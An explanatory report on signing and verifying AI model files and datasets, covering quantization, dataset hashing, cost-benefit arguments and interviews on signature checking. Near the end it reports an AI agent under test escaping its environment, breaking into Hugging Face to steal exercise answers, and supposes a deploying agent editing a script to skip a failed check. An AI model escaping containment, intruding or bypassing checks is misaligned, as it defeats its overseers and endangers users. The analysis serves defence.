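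A signed statement becomes much more useful if other people test it. Liu and Tsai propose that independent volunteers or organisations repeat each conversion and publish the result in a public log, where ordinary users can look it up. The reproducible-builds movement checks ordinary software this way, and outsiders can now rebuild more than 96 per cent of the packages in a recent version of Debian exactly. The ggufpacker project already publishes similar results for the quantized copies it makes itself.

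Checking a random sample of blocks would save work, but it is weakest against small alterations. If an attacker has changed *m* of a model's *N* blocks and the verifier rebuilds *k* randomly chosen blocks, the chance of finding a change is at least 1 − e^(−*km*/*N*). A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If 100 of them have been changed, the verifier has to rebuild about 810,000 blocks for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If only one has been changed, the verifier has to rebuild 95 per cent of the model for the same chance, so sampling saves little work.

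Trusted hardware may help where nobody can repeat a conversion exactly. The processor runs the conversion in a protected area and signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Liu and Tsai treat this as a fallback, because the statement cannot show that the program itself is correct. *Atlas* (2025) applies such hardware to the whole process of making a model, but leaves training across several machines to future work, and large models need many machines. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) instead uses zero-knowledge proofs, mathematical proofs that can establish a fact without revealing the data behind it, to show which data batches and updates produced a fine-tuned model.

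### Signed datasets and checkpoints

Gan and Ghodsi designed Sentry to check training data as well as models. One attack they want to prevent targets datasets published as lists of web addresses. If the owner of a domain lets it expire, an attacker can buy it and change the content at its addresses. A team that downloads the dataset afterwards trains on the attacker's material.

Checking a dataset during training is awkward because training programs usually shuffle the data and may mix items from many sources. Sentry therefore hashes each item separately and adds up the hashes for each source, dropping any digits that overflow a fixed length. For example, if three items had the two-digit hashes 41, 85 and 20, the sum would be 146 and Sentry would keep 46, whatever order the items arrived in. After the program has gone through the whole dataset, Sentry checks each total against the one that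 the source signed.

Each batch goes into training as soon as Sentry has hashed it, but the totals are complete only after the last batch. A team that discovers an altered dataset has therefore already trained on it once, and would have to discard that work or return to an earlier checkpoint. Gan and Ghodsi tested Sentry on 50,000 small images and about 40,000 short texts. With batches of 32 items, the checks took 13 per cent of the loading and preparation time for the images and 5 per cent for the texts. Both datasets were far smaller than a language model's training data.

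Sentry can also sign a checkpoint while the weights are still in the graphics processor's memory, before anyone can alter them on disk. It can hash each layer separately, so if a team fine-tunes only the last two layers, an auditor can confirm that the others still match the signed original. The two new layers could still contain a backdoor. Comparing layer hashes doesn't work for quantized copies, because quantization changes nearly all the weights.

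Common formats for signing data are less advanced than those for signing weights. Sigstore and OpenSSF both described training data as a later extension when they launched model signing in 2025. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* adapts a standard for signed records of where digital files come from. A dataset's record can list the files that went into it as "ingredients". If one ingredient is a compressed file, anyone who has it can decompress it and confirm that the result is the dataset. This check works because decompression, unlike quantization at present, has only one correct result.

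Sharif's proposal includes a signed statement about the training data that lists the licences and the number of suspicious documents the publisher found. The draft's example covers 15 million documents, none of them flagged. But Sharif also cites research in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model of any size. In the example, that would be one document in 60,000. Every hash would still match if the publisher overlooked those documents before signing.

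People who train or fine-tune a model are best placed to check a signed dataset because they have the data. A deployer usually never receives it. Under Sharif's scheme, a publisher could prove to an auditor that a particular document was in the training data without revealing the rest, which might help in a copyright dispute. It would not help the engineer at the insurance company, who has no particular document in mind and would want proof that the data contained no harmful ones. The engineer can only confirm who signed the statement about the data and decide whether to believe it.

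### What the engineer can do

The engineer can get a verified model onto the laptops today by quantizing it in-house. The company checks IBM's signature on the full-precision release, runs llama.cpp's quantizer on its own machine, and signs the new file with its own key. The laptops then accept only files with the company's signature. The company needs no help from IBM or anyone on Hugging Face, but it must check that its copy of llama.cpp is genuine. It should also run its safety tests on the quantized model, since tests of the original would not reveal an attack like the one in *Mind the Gap*.

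This fits an arrangement that developers have already proposed for models in general. In *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, ralphbean follows a model from its producer to a company's servers. The company's security team checks all the earlier signatures and adds its own, a quality team adds signed test results, and the server checks for both before it runs the model. A quantized copy would need only one more signed step. The security team may drop some of the earlier statements, but ralphbean warns that this breaks the publisher's signature if it covers any of the dropped files. In the proposal, the hub also signs what it receives, which Hugging Face does not yet do.

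The engineer has fewer options if the company wants someone else's fine-tuned or merged model. If the model is signed, the engineer can confirm who made it, but probably not what the maker started from or did to it. The same is true of most quantized copies that people download. A very determined engineer might rebuild a recent copy, as Liu and Tsai did, after finding the right weights, calibration file and compiler setting, but the attempt could still fail for reasons unrelated to tampering.

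A deployer can verify a converted model if the publisher signed the converted copy, or if the publisher signed the original and the deployer converts it themselves. Someone who runs an unsigned copy that a stranger converted has no signature to check. A survey of verification rates would have to count these users separately from people who had a signature and ignored it.

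## Why organisations require the check or leave it out

An organisation that runs a signed model without checking the signature may not know the signature exists. It may also have considered the check and decided against it, which can be reasonable, because checking takes time and nearly every check will confirm that the files are fine.

### When ignoring security advice is reasonable

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who ignore security advice are usually making a sensible economic choice. Everyone who follows the advice spends effort on it, but only the few who would otherwise have become victims benefit. Suppose that each victim suffers a harm *H*, and that the advice reduces a person's yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δ*p*. The advice is then worth following only if the effort it takes each year is worth less to that person than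 Δ*p* × *H*.

One of Herley's examples is the advice to read web addresses carefully to avoid phishing sites. He assumed that 0.37 per cent of users fall for phishing each year and that each victim loses 10 hours clearing up, which averages 2.22 minutes a year per user. Reading addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, so even if the advice stopped all phishing, it would take 164 times as much time as it saved. Herley also valued the time of 180 million American adults at twice the minimum wage, which puts the cost of a minute a day at $15.9 billion a year. He estimated direct losses from phishing at $60 million, most of which banks appeared to refund.

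Herley thought security specialists misjudged this because they focused on the worst case. When 0.37 per cent of people become victims, the worst case is about 270 times as bad as the average one, and users respond to the average. He knew of no evidence that a browser's certificate warning had ever saved anyone from harm.

Herley's figures are open to dispute. He assumed the minute a day, and the $60 million comes from his own earlier work. Losses were also low while some people were checking addresses and certificates, and attackers might try harder if nobody did. Herley accepted that certificates were still necessary, but he warned that it may be impossible to design worthwhile advice against very rare attacks. A swapped model is probably a very rare event for any one deployer.

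### The same calculation for a deployer

The insurance company can do a similar calculation for its claims model, which starts 7,300 times a year. If an engineer spent one minute on each check while the computer did the hashing, the checks would take 122 hours a year. With an automatic rule, staff might spend 20 hours a year approving new releases, testing and dealing with false alarms. In this example, a tampered model would create 2,000 hours of repair and investigation work for the company's staff. It would also leak the records of 100,000 customers, who would each spend two hours dealing with the consequences. All these figures except the number of starts are invented.

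The table shows how likely an attack would have to be in any one year for the check to save as much time as it takes, assuming the check would stop every attack.

| Losses counted | Checking by hand | Automatic rule |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own (2,000 hours) | 1 in 16 | 1 in 100 |
| The company's and its customers' (202,000 hours) | 1 in 1,660 | 1 in 10,100 |

If the real chance is 1 in 1,000, the company's expected loss is two hours of its own time a year, which is too little to justify even the automatic rule. If the company also counts its customers' time, the expected loss is 202 hours, and both kinds of check are worthwhile. Automating the check cuts the time it takes to about a sixth, but in this example whether the company counts its customers' losses matters far more.

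In Herley's examples, security specialists overlooked the effort their advice demanded of users. A company deciding whether to require signature checks may overlook harm to its customers, who didn't choose the model and can't check it. Lawsuits, fines and lost business can make the company bear some of that harm, which gives it more reason to require the check.

If half of all attacks happened before the publisher signed, the check would miss them and save only 101 of the 202 hours. The automatic rule would still be worthwhile, but checking by hand would not.

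A hobbyist who runs a model on a laptop is much more like Herley's user, because the hobbyist does all the work and would suffer most of the harm. Herley recommended aiming advice at the people most at risk. For model signing, that would mean persuading companies whose models handle other people's data before trying to persuade hobbyists.

### Professionals who sign but seldom check

*An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (Kalu, Singla and colleagues, 2024) describes how companies treat signatures on ordinary software. The researchers approached 30 security practitioners, and 18, from 13 organisations, agreed to interviews, which typically lasted about 50 minutes. Six came from the organising committee of KubeCon, a conference about Kubernetes and related software, and the rest were found through recommendations and the researchers' contacts.

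All 18 said that their organisations signed their finished products. Far fewer reported checking anyone's signature:

| What somebody signed | Interviewees who reported checking it |
|---|---|
| Code from colleagues | 3, from 2 organisations |
| Code from outside contributors | None |
| Source code, before turning it into a program | 4 |
| Components from other suppliers | 3, from 3 organisations |
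| The built program, before deploying it | 2, from 1 organisation |

Only five of the interviewees used outside contributors' code in their own products, so the "None" in the second row is weaker evidence than it seems.

For a deployer, checking the signature on a downloaded model is most like checking the signature on another supplier's component. The interviewees who did this mainly checked commercial software. One of them expected commercial products to be signed but would probably not check signatures on open-source products. A deployer who followed that policy might well not check an open-weight model from a hub.

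Many interviewees relied on other safeguards, such as reviewing the code, scanning it for known flaws or rebuilding it from source. These are much less useful for a model, because nobody can review billions of weights by reading them and hardly any deployer could repeat the training. An engineer who skips the signature check on a model therefore often has no other way to catch a problem that these safeguards might have caught in ordinary code.

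Most interviewees also said that open-source components are rarely signed, and that knowing who signed one doesn't make that person trustworthy. That is a good reason to ignore a stranger's signature on a quantized model, but not IBM's on Granite, since a company deploying Granite has already decided to trust IBM.

Other interviewees described signing as a formality. One said that everyone on the team signed their code but nobody really verified it, and that if a colleague stopped signing, "I don't think much would really happen." Another worked for a company that signed its container images but knew of no customers who checked them. Two people said that an effective signing policy was difficult to write, and two said that managers gave engineers no incentive to sign.

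Few of the 18 interviewees doubted that signatures work, and ten thought that signing alone could guarantee where software came from. Yet Kalu and colleagues found that the interviewees' organisations published software with better evidence of its origin than they demanded from their own suppliers. Many of the interviewees worked on supply-chain security or contributed to projects in the field, so ordinary companies probably check less.

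Six interviewees described a different routine, in which a team reviews an outside component and then signs either its approval or an internal copy. The insurance company could handle Granite the same way.

The Sigstore study by Kalu and colleagues appears to use 17 of the same 18 interviews, so it doesn't double the sample, but it does add some practical obstacles. Three interviewees had difficulty with Sigstore's public log on networks without an internet connection. One of their organisations had not adopted the log because it could not prove offline that the log contained a given entry. Other interviewees worried about what a public log would reveal. That need not be a problem for a company that only checks IBM's signatures, but it might be for one that signs its own approved models through the public service.

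Another interviewee's company distrusted open-source software and examined all outside code with extreme care. Such a company would want to verify its models, but the same distrust might lead it to refuse to install the model-signing tool.

The researchers also tried to survey a wider group, but after five months of appeals to the Sigstore community they had 13 responses, of which only seven were complete enough to analyse. The interviews explain why some specialists leave out the check, but they can't be used to estimate how often companies verify signatures.

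### A duty to sign is not a duty to check

Many official frameworks recommend signing, including the Secure Software Development Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Kalu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that national regulations did not force companies to follow such practices. They also found some of the frameworks ambiguous about whether organisations must create signatures or verify them, and at what stage. That ambiguity matters to a deployer, whose only role is to verify signatures. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, advises checking a model's signature just before loading it, but companies are free to ignore this advice.

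One interviewee said that a senior executive at their company was legally required to attest that the software it released was what the company said it was, and could be sued personally if the statement was wrong. Such a duty gives a publisher a strong reason to sign, but it doesn't oblige the customer to check the signature.

The interviewees disagreed about how much regulation had changed their practices. Nine people, from five organisations, said that standards and regulations had influenced their security practices, but usually by leading them to collect bills of materials, which list the components of a program. Only two of the nine mentioned an effect on signing. In the Sigstore study, Kalu and colleagues call the influence of regulations and standards on adopting Sigstore "significant", but they base this on four people. Two cited security frameworks, and two cited regulations such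 as Executive Order 14028, an American order on cybersecurity. All four were explaining why their organisations had adopted a signing tool, which an organisation can use without checking anyone else's signatures.

A bill of materials is a record, and having one does not stop a server from loading a tampered model. Verification can also become mere record-keeping. Four interviewees, from three organisations, saw signing mainly as a way to satisfy a requirement. If a customer's contract required the insurance company to "verify the signatures of all models", the company could comply by running the check every night and filing the results, even if it still started a model that had failed.

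A contract that protected the customer better might read:

> The supplier's servers must refuse to load a model unless a signer on the agreed list has signed it and every file matches the signature. Once a quarter, the supplier will show that a server rejected an altered copy.

The second sentence would expose a rule that accepts everything.

Refusing unsigned software can also lead publishers to sign. One interviewee said their company signed its programs largely because the platforms they ran on would otherwise block them. Users of those platforms didn't have to ask for signatures or know what they were. A cloud service that accepted only signed models could put the same pressure on AI companies, although it would have to allow for the many publishers who do not sign yet.

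### After the break-in at Hugging Face

The interviews give little reason to expect that an attack would persuade companies to start checking. Nine people described software flaws that their organisations had discovered, five described accidents and four described attacks. The organisations fixed the immediate problem in every case. In six cases they also changed their general security practices, but only one interviewee reported a change to signing, and that followed the discovery of a flaw. Schorlemmer and colleagues likewise saw no effect on signing rates after well-known attacks.

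In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the model hub Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the agent's hacking skills on a set of exercises called ExploitGym when it escaped from its test environment. Hugging Face believes it was trying to steal the solutions. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the summary of the hub's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agent supplied dataset settings that made the hub's software first reveal local files and then run the agent's own code, and from there it reached the internal network. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), an account by the consultancy noze, the agent also gained write access to the hub's source code.

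Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) says that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models and verified that its own container images and software packages were clean. The statement about models is weaker, because a search that finds nothing is less conclusive than a comparison in which everything matches.

Hugging Face's timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, was more definite. According to the summary Schneier quotes, the agent accessed no customer content except five datasets that seemed connected to the exercises, and it affected no hosted models. noze adds that the hub's review found no unauthorised changes to the source code, but that no outside investigator had confirmed the company's findings.

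Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. It did not tell them to check any weights. If the agent really did not alter the models, this advice was reasonable, and Herley would presumably have approved because it spared a huge number of people a pointless task.

A deployer who wanted to check anyway could have done so in some cases:

- Anyone with a Granite model could run IBM's command. Control of the hub would not have let an intruder sign in as IBM.
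- Anyone with a copy of an unsigned model from before 9 July could download the same version again and compare the two. If they matched, nobody had changed that file in between.
- Anyone who first downloaded an unsigned model after the break-in had to rely on Hugging Face's word, or find somebody with an older copy.

With a signature, people in the third group could have checked their models without relying on the hub. The check would apparently have found nothing wrong. A company that had never checked its models came to no harm, and its managers could conclude that they had been right not to bother. They might have concluded otherwise if an intruder with similar access had wanted to alter models rather than find test answers.

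The hub's response resembled those of the organisations in the interviews. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, and tightened controls on what its clusters may run. The measures it listed did not include signing hosted models or showing visitors which ones were signed.

### When an AI agent deploys the model

The engineer at the insurance company may soon ask an AI coding agent to find a suitable model and start it. Herley's objection would then be much weaker, because the check would no longer take up a person's attention. The agent can wait 20 minutes for the hashes and read the signing tool's documentation every time.

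But the agent's task is to get the model running, and security is secondary to that, as it was for the email users of 1999. An agent that follows Hugging Face's download guide won't come across a signature check. One that checks anyway may take the signer's account name from the model's page, which an attacker can write to mislead agents.

The agent may also have permission to edit the script that runs the check, so it could bypass the check when it fails. The agent that broke into Hugging Face apparently tried to steal the answers to its exercises instead of solving them. OpenAI was testing that agent's ability to hack, so its behaviour isn't representative of coding agents. Still, an agent told only to get the claims tool working could bypass the signature check to do so. The company can guard against this by keeping the rule and the list of signers where the deploying agent can't change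 them.

Researchers could test agents more easily than people, because an agent can repeat the same task hundreds of times. They could ask an agent to deploy a signed model without mentioning signatures. They would alter one file in half of the trials and record whether the agent ran the check, where it found the signer's name and what it did after a failure. In a second round, they would add one sentence asking the agent to verify the signature. If agents skipped the check in the first round and did it properly in the second, a company could correct the problem by adding that sentence to its standing instructions.
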